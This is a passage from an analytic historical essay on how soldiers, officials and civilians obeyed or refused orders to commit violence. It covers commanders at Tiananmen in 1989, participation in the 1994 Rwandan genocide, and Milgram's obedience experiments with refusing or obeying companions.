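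Then he objected that the protests were a mass political movement and that the leadership should deal with them mainly by political means. If force was necessary, the police should be enough, and any field army troops should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He suggested that the highest party and state bodies discuss the matter again. He said that in battle the two sides were clear, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and whoever carried out the task badly would become "a sinner in history". He added that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. One of the generals present later told investigators that nobody spoke for about a minute.

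Liu rebuked Xu and insisted that he, as commander, pass on the order. Xu went to the duty room and telephoned it to Wang Fuyi, the political commissar of the 38th. According to Wang's testimony, Xu added that he disagreed with the order and could not command, and that the others would have to decide who would. That evening Xu rang Liu to say that he had passed on the order and did not want to hear about the matter again.

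Xu told the court that the unit should carry out the order resolutely, but "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate". He refused only for himself and handed his troops over to whoever would lead them, whereas Lieutenant Sibille in Belarus had kept his whole company out of the killing. Xu's lawyer asked for leniency on the grounds that the refusal was personal and Xu had not obstructed the troops, calling his conduct "passive non-execution". The prosecutor replied that Xu had passed on the order only under pressure, and that an army commander who refuses to command is disobeying orders.

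The main dispute was over whether Xu had challenged the party's right to command the army. Liu testified that Xu had called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the party's name. Xu denied this but agreed that he had suggested a role for the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Torigian thinks Xu probably mentioned the Congress but did not question the party's authority. This is plausible for a career officer of his rank, but Xu also had good reason to play down the most dangerous thing he was accused of saying.

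Xu Qinxian was less resolute than his reputation suggests. Torigian writes that on 19 May officers of the 38th persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and that he gave instructions for the preparations. In the indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), prosecutors allege that he never afterwards told the region's leaders he would carry out the order. Both may be true, since he made his promise to his own colleagues. In an older version, which the 8964 Museum repeats, he calmly tells interrogators that the People's Army had never suppressed the people and that he would not sully its history. But in the transcript he calls his state of mind "conflicted and painful" and tries to persuade the court that he had not committed a crime.

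That doesn't make the refusal insincere. He was ill and had no time to prepare for the order, and he must have expected to lose his career. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. In 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

### How the army replaced him

Xu changed his mind too late. On the night of 18 May, hours after the meeting, Yang Shangkun had decided to remove him. The leadership cut off his contact with officers of the 38th and formally dismissed him on 23 May. By then the 38th had set off for Beijing without him, and crowds had stopped it on 20 May.

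Xu's superiors took seriously the risk that others would follow his example. News that something had happened to him reached the students at once, and rumours spread through the army that the officers of the 38th had resigned together. In response, the army assembled those officers, had them condemn their former commander and made them promise complete obedience. Each officer heard all his colleagues side with the leadership, so one who privately agreed with Xu would have found it hard to know whether anyone else did.

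The 38th carried out the bloodiest advance of the operation under its new commander. Xu's refusal may have contributed to this by putting the unit under suspicion and giving it more to prove. But no officer of the 38th is on record as saying so, and its soldiers also met violent resistance on their route, so the suspicion may have made little difference.

Xu had argued in his defence that the troops would enforce martial law whether or not he commanded them. He was right. An army always has a deputy ready to take over if its commander is killed, so a ruler can also remove a commander who refuses an order. In 1941 the SS had broken up Friedrich Dern's battalion after he refused on its behalf. The Chinese leadership did not need to break up Xu's troops, because he had refused only for himself.

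A refusal by the whole unit would have been harder to deal with. If Xu had told Wang Fuyi to keep the troops in barracks, the leadership would have had to find another 15,000 men within two days or win back the officers of the 38th one by one. It could probably have done so before 3 June. Torigian suggests that Xu may have hoped his objection alone would make the leaders reconsider, since they would want the 38th and its commander on their side.

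### Other commanders who held back

There is evidence that Xu was not the only one to hesitate, although Deng afterwards praised the army for its unflinching loyalty. The evidence varies in quality. In the table below, "documented" claims rest on a record or publication from the time, "reported" claims on a named witness or historian, and "rumoured" claims on an anonymous or secondhand source.

| Conduct | Main evidence | Grade |
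|---|---|---|
| Xu Qinxian declines to command the 38th Group Army | Indictment and trial video | Documented |
| Soldiers express doubt, confusion and panic | Army speeches and reports in Jacobs and Buckley | Documented |
| Two retired marshals warn against bloodshed | Statements published on 21 May, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Documented |
| Seven retired generals ask for the troops to withdraw | Zhang Gang, who wrote down the text, in Jacobs and Buckley | Reported |
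| Xu Feng keeps the 116th Division out of the city centre on 3 and 4 June | Li Xiaoming, in Wang | Reported |
| The commander and commissar of the 28th Group Army resist passively | Wu Renhua, in China Change | Reported |
| The main body of the 1st Tank Division stops for the crowds | Wu Renhua, in China Change | Reported |
| A company commander deserts in mid-June | Li Xiaoming, in Wang | Reported |
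| 150 active and retired commanders make a submission | Unnamed sources, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Rumoured |
| An armed police commander refuses an order as illegal | Reports circulating in China, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Rumoured |
| Regional commanders stay away from a meeting called by Yang Shangkun | US intelligence cable, in Byrne | Rumoured |

The generals' letter is one of the better supported of the reported cases, since Torigian also accepts it. Zhang, a former party researcher, says that a colonel named Wang Dong organised it and dictated the text and the names to him by telephone. Copies circulated in Beijing in May, but few people could tell whether they were genuine, which weakened their effect. The signatories were also retired, so they could support a soldier who wanted to refuse but had no troops of their own to withhold.

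Xu Feng's evasion is the most striking case, though Li is the only source for it. According to Li, Xu, who commanded the 116th Division, put on civilian clothes on 3 June and went out to see what was happening in the city. When he came back, he climbed into the communications vehicle and said he could not get through or receive orders. A battalion commander, whom Li thought rather simple-minded, asked how that could be when his own signalman had just picked up a message asking where the division was. The division spent the night driving round outside the city. At about midnight an armoured vehicle cleared the roadblocks, but the division did not follow it in.

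Wu learned of the case from Li, so Wu's acceptance of it doesn't independently confirm it. But Li had little to gain from inventing a humane commander, and he said that other men in the division later shot at people, which a witness trying to clear his unit would have left out.

The army's later treatment of these officers also gives the reports some support. Xu Feng had to leave the army for a civilian job. The army moved the commander of the 28th Group Army, He Yanran, and its commissar, Zhang Mingchun, to deputy posts in provincial commands. Li regarded the transfer of his own army commander, Fu Binyao, to Xinjiang as punishment for a lack of vigour. But armies move officers for many reasons, and Li's opinion is the only evidence that Fu's transfer was a punishment.

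Xu Qinxian was not the only commander who held back, but he is the only serving commander known for certain to have objected to his superiors in person. The others, as far as anyone knows, delayed, stopped or lost radio contact. One of the American sources in Byrne's collection remarked that "reluctance does not mean disobedience". There is no sign that the commanders who held back had agreed to do so together, as Entrich and Riebstein had in Ukraine, and each seems to have acted on his own.

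### What kept the units in line

Because the force was so large, separate decisions of this kind posed almost no threat to the leadership. Suppose that each of 19 formations had a 20% chance of holding back and decided independently. The chance that at least one would hold back is almost 99%, but the chance that more than half would is less than 0.2%. If all 19 acted alike, that second chance would be 20%. The protesters needed many units to refuse together, because one reluctant formation could not keep the army out of the square while others approached from different directions.

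Jacobs and Buckley report that party elders mobilised so many troops partly because Xu refused. His refusal may therefore have made later refusals less effective.

Command in the Chinese army was also divided. Each large unit had a commander and a political commissar, who was responsible for its loyalty to the party. When Xu would not command, the order went to his commissar, Wang Fuyi, and that night the region's leaders asked Wang to try to persuade Xu. So a commander who wanted to keep his unit out needed his commissar to agree, or at least not to interfere. According to Wu, the commander and commissar held back together in the 28th Group Army and in the main body of the 1st Tank Division. If each independently had a 20% chance of being willing to keep a unit out, both would be willing only 4% of the time. The true chance was probably higher, because they lived and worked side by side.

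A 1980 party document, which Xu cited at his trial, allowed members who disagreed with a decision to keep their opinion and state it inside the party, but required them to carry out the decision unless doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. Many officers could therefore object privately without affecting what their units did. Xu came close to this when he distinguished between himself and the 38th.

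The leadership also made it hard for doubters to find one another and refuse together. Wu suspects that it summoned generals one at a time to hear the martial law order so that they could not share their concerns, although he infers this from Xu's case. It gave orders orally, which left no text to compare or dispute. According to Zhang Gang, Deng and his allies disconnected many of the "red phones" on which senior officials talked to each other. Ordinary soldiers spent three days in May listening to residents and then ten days hearing only their officers, and every unit received the same political instruction.

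Several officers had stronger reasons to obey than fear of punishment. Torigian argues that for their generation, rejecting Deng meant rejecting the party that had given their lives meaning. Even Zhao Ziyang, who would not enforce martial law, accepted Deng's right to decide on it. American intelligence analysts concluded in August 1989 that most disagreements in the leadership had ended by late May, partly because the leaders shared a fear of disorder. On this view, some reluctant commanders obeyed because they had changed their minds, or because they thought a divided army would be worse than a bad order.

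Soldiers also feared being in the only unit that held back. They could not count on other units to refuse too, and a unit that stayed away risked being taken for an enemy. Rumours of mutiny mostly frightened men who did not want to shoot, rather than encouraging them. Soldiers heard that disloyal units might turn their guns on other armies, and when the 116th Division left its camp, Li took a rifle and extra ammunition because he thought the division might have to fight the 38th Army. The army documents contain no sign that units actually fought each other.

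For two nights, the 116th Division's commander had kept his men away from the killing through evasion. That ended at six in the morning on 5 June, when the 38th Army's director of operations drove up in a vehicle with a machine gun mounted on the front and led the division into Beijing. Li felt that it was going in under escort. People in the buildings along the way shouted "Fascists!" and "Killers!", and some of the soldiers fired at them. Later that morning, one company shot its way to the Xinhua news agency to rescue another, and a soldier told Li that he had emptied a whole magazine at people in the street.

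## Soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda, mainly from the Hutu majority, killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's leaders could call on several separate forces, whereas China's leaders had sent more units of a single army into Beijing than they needed. Rwanda's leaders also recruited civilians to kill people they knew. Most Hutu men did not kill anyone, but in nearly every community where Tutsi lived, enough of them took part for the genocide to go ahead without the rest.

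The genocide took place during a civil war. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi exiles, had invaded from Uganda in October 1990. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a power-sharing agreement in August 1993, which Hutu extremists opposed. On the evening of 6 April 1994, missiles brought down his plane near the capital, Kigali, and historians still dispute who fired them. Within days the extremists controlled the government.

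### The forces and their chains of command

Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a retired officer at the Ministry of Defence, took charge on the night of the crash because the minister was abroad and the army's chief of staff had died with the president. But many of his fellow officers did not support him, according to a 1999 Human Rights Watch report by the historian Alison Des Forges. Sixteen senior officers met that night and rejected both his proposal for a military government and his candidate for chief of staff, choosing Colonel Marcel Gatsinzi instead. The next morning, about a hundred officers again rejected a military government.

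Bagosora did not need their agreement to begin the killing. He had a private radio link to the Presidential Guard, an elite army unit, and apparently directed operations by telephone during the meeting. Within an hour of the crash, soldiers from the Guard and the reconnaissance battalion had surrounded the home of the moderate prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Men from the paracommando battalion were soon killing civilians on the hill the missiles had come from.

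The soldiers who found Uwilingiyimana the next day disagreed about what to do. She asked them to take her to a military camp, and a small group, including some men from the south, was willing. Others wanted to kill her at once. A captain of the Presidential Guard reportedly arrived and gave the order, and a lieutenant of the gendarmerie, the national police force, shot her.

The gendarmerie was divided too. Lieutenant Colonel Innocent Bavugamenshi, who headed the unit protecting opposition politicians, had sent reinforcements to the prime minister, but they never reached her. Gendarmerie majors in Butare and Kibuye tried to prevent massacres. But in Gitarama, a local mayor thought most of the gendarmes supported the killing.

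The best-known militias were the Interahamwe, attached to Habyarimana's party, and the Impuzamugambi, attached to a more extreme one. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, by the economist Rogall (2015), reports that they recruited mostly unemployed young men in the big cities. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers, particularly from the Presidential Guard, had trained them. About 2,000 militiamen were in Kigali by early April. The militias were formally separate from the army, but they were likely to act with the Guard because they shared its instructors and political allies.

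Civilians received their orders mainly through the local administration. Rwanda had 11 prefectures, each under a prefect, and 145 communes under burgomasters (mayors), who worked with their own communal policemen. Below the communes were about 1,500 sectors and more than 6,000 cells, each with its own official.

*Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom, 2005) describes how the killing began in a remote cell in Shyanda, a southern commune. For more than two weeks after the president's death, Hutu and Tutsi there patrolled and guarded the roads together, unsure who was burning houses on the neighbouring hills. Then the new prefect called the burgomaster to a meeting. After the burgomaster returned, two of his assistants led looting raids on Tutsi homes during what were officially night patrols. They came to the sector's centre, demanded to know where the Tutsi were and told the crowd not to eat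 the cows until their work was done. A local butcher, a known extremist, organised search parties, which in one day killed almost all of the 41 Tutsi from the cell who died.

A man who had joined the patrols to protect his village could end up in a group of killers without having volunteered for one.

### Officers who objected

On 9 April, three senior officers (Gatsinzi, Colonel Léonidas Rusatira and another colonel) asked the defence minister to condemn the atrocities and dismantle the group behind them. This is Rusatira's own account, reported in a US diplomatic cable, Brazeal's *Colonel Blames Right Wing Military for Kigali's Nightmare* (1994).

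Human Rights Watch reports that Rusatira appealed to the new prime minister on 16 April. Six days later he returned with General Augustin Ndindiliyimana of the gendarmerie to warn that the slaughter was demoralising the troops and was "a prelude to defeat". The politicians called the killings self-defence, and reportedly added that they had another way to carry them out if soldiers refused to take part.

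As in Beijing, one force's refusal could not protect the victims while others were ready to do the killing. The dissenting officers also had few troops. Rusatira commanded a military school, where Bagosora and his supporters had placed him so that he would have no combat units. When he summoned the head of the Presidential Guard, the man refused to come. A junior officer took an armoured vehicle from Ndindiliyimana's command, and the general could not get it back. The government removed Gatsinzi as chief of staff on 16 April, after ten days in the post, and replaced him with Bagosora's original candidate. At the same time, it promoted Gatsinzi and Rusatira to general, perhaps to win them over.

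More junior officers could at least protect people within their reach. Lieutenant Colonel Nzungize, who commanded a camp in the north, worked with Belgian soldiers to bring 350 to 400 people to safety on 7 April. Bavugamenshi later protected thousands of Tutsi in a camp for displaced people. Gendarmes in Butare and Kibuye had also been trying to prevent massacres, but the army's general staff sent them to the front, although it had thousands of combat troops available. In Gikongoro the commander of the gendarmerie tried to restrain a subordinate who favoured the attacks, and was replaced by an officer who made no effort to stop them.

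### Butare, Gitarama and Giti

Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the Tutsi prefect of Butare, opposed the killing from the start. He and many of his burgomasters travelled around the prefecture, faced down crowds and arrested attackers, and relatively few Tutsi died there before mid-April. The government dismissed him on 17 April. Soldiers or gendarmes later executed him, and his family was also killed.

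His refusal had supported every burgomaster who wanted to keep order, and they all lost that support at once when he was dismissed. In Maraba commune, the burgomaster and a sector official had appealed for calm. Rwanda's new president visited the commune at about the time of the dismissal, and McDoom writes that the burgomaster committed himself to the genocide over the radio that evening. Within days, attackers massacred most of the Tutsi who had taken refuge at the local parish. Only 26 of the 84 Tutsi living in the cell McDoom studied there survived.

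In neighbouring Gitarama, Prefect Fidèle Uwizeye kept his post but lost control of the prefecture. At first, when militiamen from Kigali raided it, Hutu and Tutsi residents fought them off together under their local officials and killed some of them. Then, on 12 April, the government moved its headquarters into the prefecture, and hundreds of militiamen followed. One of them shot at the burgomaster of Taba and killed the communal policeman who was with him.

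On 18 April Uwizeye and his burgomasters met the prime minister and other national leaders and asked for help in restoring order. The politicians berated them for failing to support the militias, and one minister accused some of them of being rebel accomplices. Nobody told them outright to kill Tutsi, but one burgomaster later testified that such a threat "is the same as saying go on and do that". According to Human Rights Watch, the officials went home frightened, without discussing what they had heard. They had resisted together until then, but now each had to decide alone whether to continue. Some soon gave in, including Jean-Paul Akayesu, the burgomaster of Taba.

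In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, the political scientist Straus (2004) identifies Giti, a commune in the northern prefecture of Byumba, as the only place under government control where he found no genocide. Its burgomaster was among the officials who continued to deter attacks and arrest attackers. He may not have had to hold out as long as officials in the south, because the RPF already held or soon captured several other communes in the area.

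Straus counts 133 communes where genocide took place. The killing began at very different times, but outside rebel-held areas and the demilitarised zone, Giti was the only commune without genocide. The government created much of this uniformity by removing officials who obstructed its plans. It dismissed several dozen more in May and June, and began paying the heads of cells, who had previously received no state salary.

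### How many people took part

Estimates of the number of perpetrators have ranged from tens of thousands to three million, more than the entire adult Hutu population. For his estimate, Straus interviewed 210 sentenced prisoners who had confessed, chosen mostly at random from 15 prisons across the country. He asked how many people had been in their attack group and how many administrative cells they had come from. The answers gave an average of 22 attackers per cell. He multiplied this by about 5,850, his estimate of the number of cells where genocide took place, to get a base figure of about 129,000 perpetrators.

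Group membership changed from one attack to the next, so Straus raised the number per cell from 22 to between 30 and 35. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, lowered the figure for communes with few attacks, and arrived at 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators. He had no systematic way to calculate the increase per cell, which accounts for a large part of the total. The prisoners had little reason to lie about the size of their groups, but they may have misremembered it.

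In the largest study, *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) used records from about 1.6 million trials in the gacaca courts, community courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide. They matched the records to count people rather than trials, and found 847,233 to 888,307 participants. The courts had convicted 229,069 to 234,155 of them of a violent offence. The other 618,164 to 654,152, nearly three-quarters, had committed only property crimes.

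The gacaca courts made mistakes. Some people intimidated witnesses or made false accusations, and some of the accused falsely confessed to get lighter sentences. Still, the courts' count of violent offenders is close to Straus's estimate, which he reached by a very different method.

Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues also list higher estimates of violent participation by McDoom, David Yanagizawa-Drott and René Lemarchand. The table compares them all with the roughly 1.26 million economically active Hutu men aged 18 to 54 whom Straus derives from the 1991 census:

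| Estimate | Violent participants | Share of adult Hutu men |
|---|---|---|
| Straus | 175,000–210,000 | 14–17% |
| Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | 229,000–234,000 | 18–19% |
| McDoom (2021) | 423,000 | 34% |
| Yanagizawa-Drott | 510,000 | 41% |
| Lemarchand | 350,000–600,000 | 28–48% |

The shares are slightly too high, because some perpetrators were women, teenagers or older men. Obedience in Rwanda was not near-universal, because even by the highest estimate most Hutu men did not take part in the violence. By the two best-documented estimates, more than four in five did not.

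These are not strictly obedience rates, because nobody knows how many men were ordered to kill. A man who took no part may have refused, hidden or never been asked. Many who did not kill helped in other ways. If nearly 90% of all gacaca participants were men, as Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found, the number of men convicted of violence or property crimes was around 60% of the number of adult Hutu men counted in 1991. Taking a neighbour's roof tiles was much less serious than killing him, but it gave a man a reason not to want the neighbour back.

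The organisers could carry out the genocide without the men who abstained. Straus estimates that 30 to 35 of the roughly 200 adult Hutu men in an average cell took part in attacks. At Józefów, too, the officers needed only enough willing men for the firing squads, not the whole battalion. A minority of the perpetrators probably did most of the killing. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If that was typical of ordinary civilian perpetrators, the 10% of perpetrators who were soldiers, militiamen or especially zealous killers could have caused about 75% of the deaths.

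### Killers in the same households and neighbourhoods

The minority who killed were spread unevenly through the population. McDoom (2013), in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of Tare, a sector of Maraba commune. He counted people as participants if they had joined at least one group that killed someone. Of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over, 188 (22%) had taken part.

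Participants tended to live near one another. A man's odds of taking part rose by 4% for each additional percentage point of convicted participants among the residents within 100 metres of his home, so ten more percentage points would raise his odds by almost half. The effect weakened with distance and disappeared at 300 metres.

The association within households was much stronger. On average, the share of other household members who took part was almost ten times as high for convicted men as for non-participants. In McDoom's statistical model, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with 21 to 25% higher odds that a man took part. At that rate, one other killer in a household of five would multiply a man's odds more than a hundredfold, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But members of a household almost certainly tended to make the same choice.

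The evidence that leaders influenced participation was weaker. Convicted participants lived on average 170 metres from the nearest person who had planned or led an attack, compared with 220 metres for non-participants, but the difference held in only some of McDoom's models. Living near Tutsi families did not make men less likely to join the attacks.

Brothers and sisters also tended to behave alike. Wippell, Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Blood and Bloodshed*, linked more than 300,000 siblings in the gacaca records. The higher the share of a person's siblings who had committed violence, the more likely that person was to have committed violence rather than a property crime. In 38 interviews, people convicted of violence described siblings imitating, coercing and restraining one another, so a family could also help its members stay out of the killing. But the study compares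 violent offenders with looters, so it cannot explain why other people did neither.

McDoom thinks neighbours and relatives influenced one another, and the effect fades with distance, which supports him. But the reflection problem described by Manski applies here too. Members of a household have the same income, hear the same rumours and open the door to the same recruiter, so they might behave alike without influencing one another. Witnesses in the gacaca courts may also have found it easier to accuse a second member of a family they already held responsible. Wider networks seem to have mattered as well. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, an account of McDoom's research, reports that the killers had much bigger social networks than people who stayed out of the violence. That would have made them easier to recruit, whatever their motives.

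### What one more militiaman added

Soldiers and militiamen travelled around the country to start massacres, and Rogall estimated how many civilians joined in as a result. Comparing villages that had many militiamen with villages that had few would be misleading, because the militias may have gone where they expected support, or where local people were too reluctant to kill without them.

Rogall therefore looked for something that affected where the militias could go but had no other connection with the violence. Most roads were dirt tracks, and the genocide overlapped with a rainy season. Heavy rain would have slowed vehicles, especially those heading to villages far from a main road. To measure how hard each village was to reach, he multiplied its distance from the main road by the rain that fell along the track during the genocide.

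Remote villages differ from others in many ways, including income and education, so he controlled for distance. He also controlled for the usual rainfall along each track at that time of year and for rainfall in the village. That left unusual rain on the track to the village during those weeks.

The method assumes that this rain affected civilian killing only by delaying the armed groups. It would fail if the rain also kept away civilian killers from elsewhere, or people bringing news and instructions. Rogall argues that this is unlikely to matter because civilians mostly killed close to home. The argument is reasonable, but officials and messengers used the same roads.

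Rogall found that one additional member of an armed group led to about 7.3 additional civilian perpetrators. The final version in the *American Economic Review* kept this figure, as its abstract in his *Data and Code* (2021) confirms. The men seem to have needed to be there in person, since radio propaganda could not make up for their absence.

The American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021) attributes more than 80% of the deaths to some 50,000 soldiers and militiamen, about 10% of the perpetrators. That figure includes killings by the civilians they mobilised, and extending the estimate to the whole country is risky. If each of the 50,000 men had brought in 7.3 civilians, the total would be 365,000, far more than all the violent offenders that Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found. Rogall measured participation by the number of people prosecuted and put the civilian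 total at about 430,000, so his data may count some people more than once. If so, the true number of civilians per militiaman could be lower, though the militias' arrival may still have had a large effect.

If Rogall is broadly right, the armed groups were a shared cause of killing across Rwanda, even in villages too far apart to influence one another. Stopping these groups early, or even blocking the roads, might have kept many civilians from killing without anyone having to persuade them not to.

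### Why people took part, and who would then act together

Researchers have proposed several motives, and each implies a different pattern of who acts together:

| Motive | People likely to act together |
|---|---|
| Orders | Everyone under the same official, once he supports the killing |
| Coercion by neighbours | People who live close to active killers |
| Fear in the war | Communities near the front or expecting a rebel advance |
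| Hatred | People with the same extremist beliefs, wherever they live |
| Gain | People who live near Tutsi with cattle or other property |

In Butare, killing in Maraba and Shyanda began soon after the burgomasters came under pressure from above, which fits the explanation based on orders. Rogall also concludes that in most villages civilians obeyed the militiamen without being forced. Living near a leader had only a weak effect in Tare, but this is little evidence against the explanation, because the whole sector covered less than six square kilometres and an organiser could easily reach all of it. Orders from officials can't explain everything, though. McDoom told the LSE that violence began early even in some areas where local officials opposed it, which suggested to him that there was also pressure from below.

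Some of that pressure came from neighbours. Of the 210 prisoners Straus interviewed, only one said he had attacked alone. In later work, which McDoom quotes, Straus concluded that coercion and pressure among Hutu were central to mass participation. Perpetrators have an obvious reason to say that others forced them. The clustering within 200 metres fits their account, but conformity without threats would produce the same pattern. Rogall infers that in about 9% of villages, where marriages between Hutu and Tutsi were common, militiamen had to force people to join the killing.

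Fear of the RPF was strongest near the front. In a cell of Nkuli commune in the north, soldiers and villagers had treated Tutsi as rebel accomplices for years. They began killing on 7 April and within two days had killed 53 of the 60 Tutsi there. Yet in Shyanda, far to the south, nearly all the Tutsi were also killed once the killing began. McDoom argues that mass participation required the belief that the war was a struggle between Hutu and Tutsi, but that this belief led to genocide only where the authorities committed themselves to genocide.

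Hatred explains some of the organisers, such as the butcher in Shyanda, better than it explains the people who followed them. If hatred had been enough, his neighbours would not have guarded the roads alongside Tutsi for two weeks. Relations in Tare had also been good before the genocide, and 38 couples there were mixed, but men still joined the attacks. Having little hatred beforehand therefore did little to stop men from joining once others had started.

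The organisers also used the prospect of gain to motivate people. In Gitarama a minister asked people why they had not done their "work" and suggested that Tutsi cattle were waiting for them to eat. Hundreds of thousands of people were convicted only of property crimes, which shows that looting was widespread but that many looters did not join in the killing. Gain could hold a group together only while there was property left to divide. According to Human Rights Watch, as fewer Tutsi remained, Hutu attacked one another over property and power, often with the same accusations they had used against Tutsi.

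## Experiments on obedience when others obey or refuse

Laboratory experiments can avoid Manski's reflection problem because the experimenter can script what a person's companions do and see whether he follows them. The psychologist Stanley Milgram did this at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, when he ordered volunteers to give another person electric shocks. About 65% obeyed to the end when they were alone with the experimenter, but only 10% did after two companions had refused.

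### The standard experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area came to the laboratory one at a time for what they believed was a study of memory. Each met an actor posing as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

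The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and had to give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four standard replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. He could keep his $4.50 whether or not he obeyed.

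Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. In this version the learner's only protest was to pound on the wall at 300 and 315 volts. In a later version he protested aloud, and vehemently from 150 volts. Again 26 of 40 obeyed to the end. Milgram used that later version as the baseline for his experiments with groups.

### Two companions who refuse

Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, gave each subject two fellow teachers, both actors. One read out the words, the second said whether the answers were right, and the subject gave the shocks. After 150 volts the first actor refused to go on and moved to a chair in another part of the room. After 210 volts the second did the same, saying he was not willing to shock a man against his will. The experimenter then told the subject to continue alone. Only 4 of 40 subjects continued to the end.

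The second refusal seems to have mattered more than the first. Between the two refusals, 12 of the 39 men still taking part stopped, compared with 7 of 39 over the same range of voltages in the baseline experiment, a difference that chance could easily explain. But as soon as the second actor walked away, 12 of the remaining 27 men stopped, at a voltage where nobody in the baseline experiment had stopped.

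*Replicating Milgram* (2009), by the American psychologist Jerry Burger, also suggests that one refuser may have little effect. Burger ended his experiment at 150 volts to spare his volunteers distress. Of the 30 who first watched an actor posing as a fellow teacher refuse at 90 volts, 19 were still ready to go past 150, compared with 28 of the 40 who saw nobody refuse. But the actor refused before the learner had asked to be let out, when the volunteers had less reason to follow him.

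Milgram suggests several reasons the two refusers had so much influence. Some subjects may not have thought of refusing until they saw someone do it. Subjects also saw that little happened to the refusers and that the experimenter could not make them return. The actors stayed in the room, so a subject who carried on did so in front of two people who disapproved. He also had nobody left to share the responsibility with.

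But a few subjects reacted in the opposite way. One man saw the two refusals as a reason to continue, and he obeyed to the end. He worried that if he stopped as well, the experimenter might need months to finish the study.

The subjects' own explanations were unreliable. Of the 36 who refused, 27 said they would have done so without the actors' example, and only four were sure that the example had made the difference. Yet only 14 of 40 had refused in the baseline experiment, so perhaps half of those 27 were wrong. This matters for research on massacres, which relies heavily on testimony, because even a witness with nothing to hide may underestimate how much he followed others.

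### Companions who obey

Milgram then tried the reverse, having the two actors follow every instruction, show no sympathy for the learner and disapprove if the subject tried to leave. Of 40 subjects, 29 obeyed to the end, only three more than in the baseline experiment.

The table compares this result with Milgram's other experiments on companions, using the counts that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, and Milgram himself report:

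| Situation | Subjects | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject alone, ordered to raise the shocks | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Two companions refuse | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Two companions obey | 40 | 29 (72.5%) |
| A companion gives the shocks, subject does another task | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
| No order, subject alone chooses the level | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| No order, two companions keep proposing higher levels | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |

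A difference of three men could easily be due to chance. When Milgram repeated one experiment with different actors as the learner and experimenter, the number who obeyed fell from 26 to 20. By that standard, the fall from 26 to 4 after two companions refused is far too large to be due to chance.

Milgram explained the small effect of obedient companions by arguing that the experimenter had already won over everyone who was open to pressure, and that the 14 who resisted him could also resist two strangers. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. By Milgram's calculation, eight of those 14 would have had to obey for the result to be statistically significant.

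If he is right, companions matter most when they oppose the authority. A soldier in a unit where everyone obeys might be about as likely to obey without his comrades, but far less likely if two comrades openly refused.

In another experiment the subject read out the words while an actor gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 subjects stayed to the end. In the previous experiment, where the subject also had obedient companions but pressed the switch himself, 29 did. The higher number is mainly evidence of the effect of dividing the labour, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of peer pressure. The policemen who found it easier to guard a cordon than to shoot were in a similar position to the subjects who only read out the words.

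### Companions who propose higher shocks

The experiment that best isolates conformity is one where nobody ordered the subject to increase the shocks. *The Perils of Obedience* first describes what people did when they could choose any shock level. The average shock was below 60 volts, and 38 of 40 subjects never went beyond 150, so very few people wanted to hurt the learner.

Milgram then put the subject with two actors and let each of the three propose a shock level. The actors always spoke first and went up a step each time. The learner received the lowest of the three proposals, so the subject could keep the shock down by naming a low number, but many did not. According to Browning, the subjects varied widely, but on average they went about halfway between not increasing the shocks and matching the actors step for step.

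Seven of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with one of 40 who chose alone. That difference could just about be chance, and the rise in the average shock level is better evidence. It suggests that companions can lead people to harm someone when no authority is asking for it. Companions could make less difference in the experiment where they obeyed, because the experimenter was already pushing participants in the same direction.

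### How much correlation this implies

Milgram drew all his subjects from the same area and balanced each group for age and occupation. They still obeyed at very different rates depending on whether two companions obeyed or refused.

In a real force, the same readiness to follow others would produce a weaker correlation if early refusals were rare. Suppose that in each of many units, the members watch two comrades act before deciding. As in Milgram's experiments, each member has a 10% chance of obeying if the two comrades refuse and a 72.5% chance if they obey. If the two comrades refuse in half of the units, the intraclass correlation, ρ, is about 0.40. If they refuse in only one unit in 20, it is about 0.09.

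Milgram's results also give an idea of how much a shared setting matters. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of his experiments, and in most of them the subject had no companions. Obedience fell when the learner was closer to the subject and when the experimenter was further away. Twelve of 40 subjects obeyed when they had to hold the learner's hand to a metal plate, and 9 of 40 when the experimenter left and asked them to continue alone. Three of 20 obeyed when the learner was a friend or relative, and 4 of 20 when two experimenters contradicted each other.

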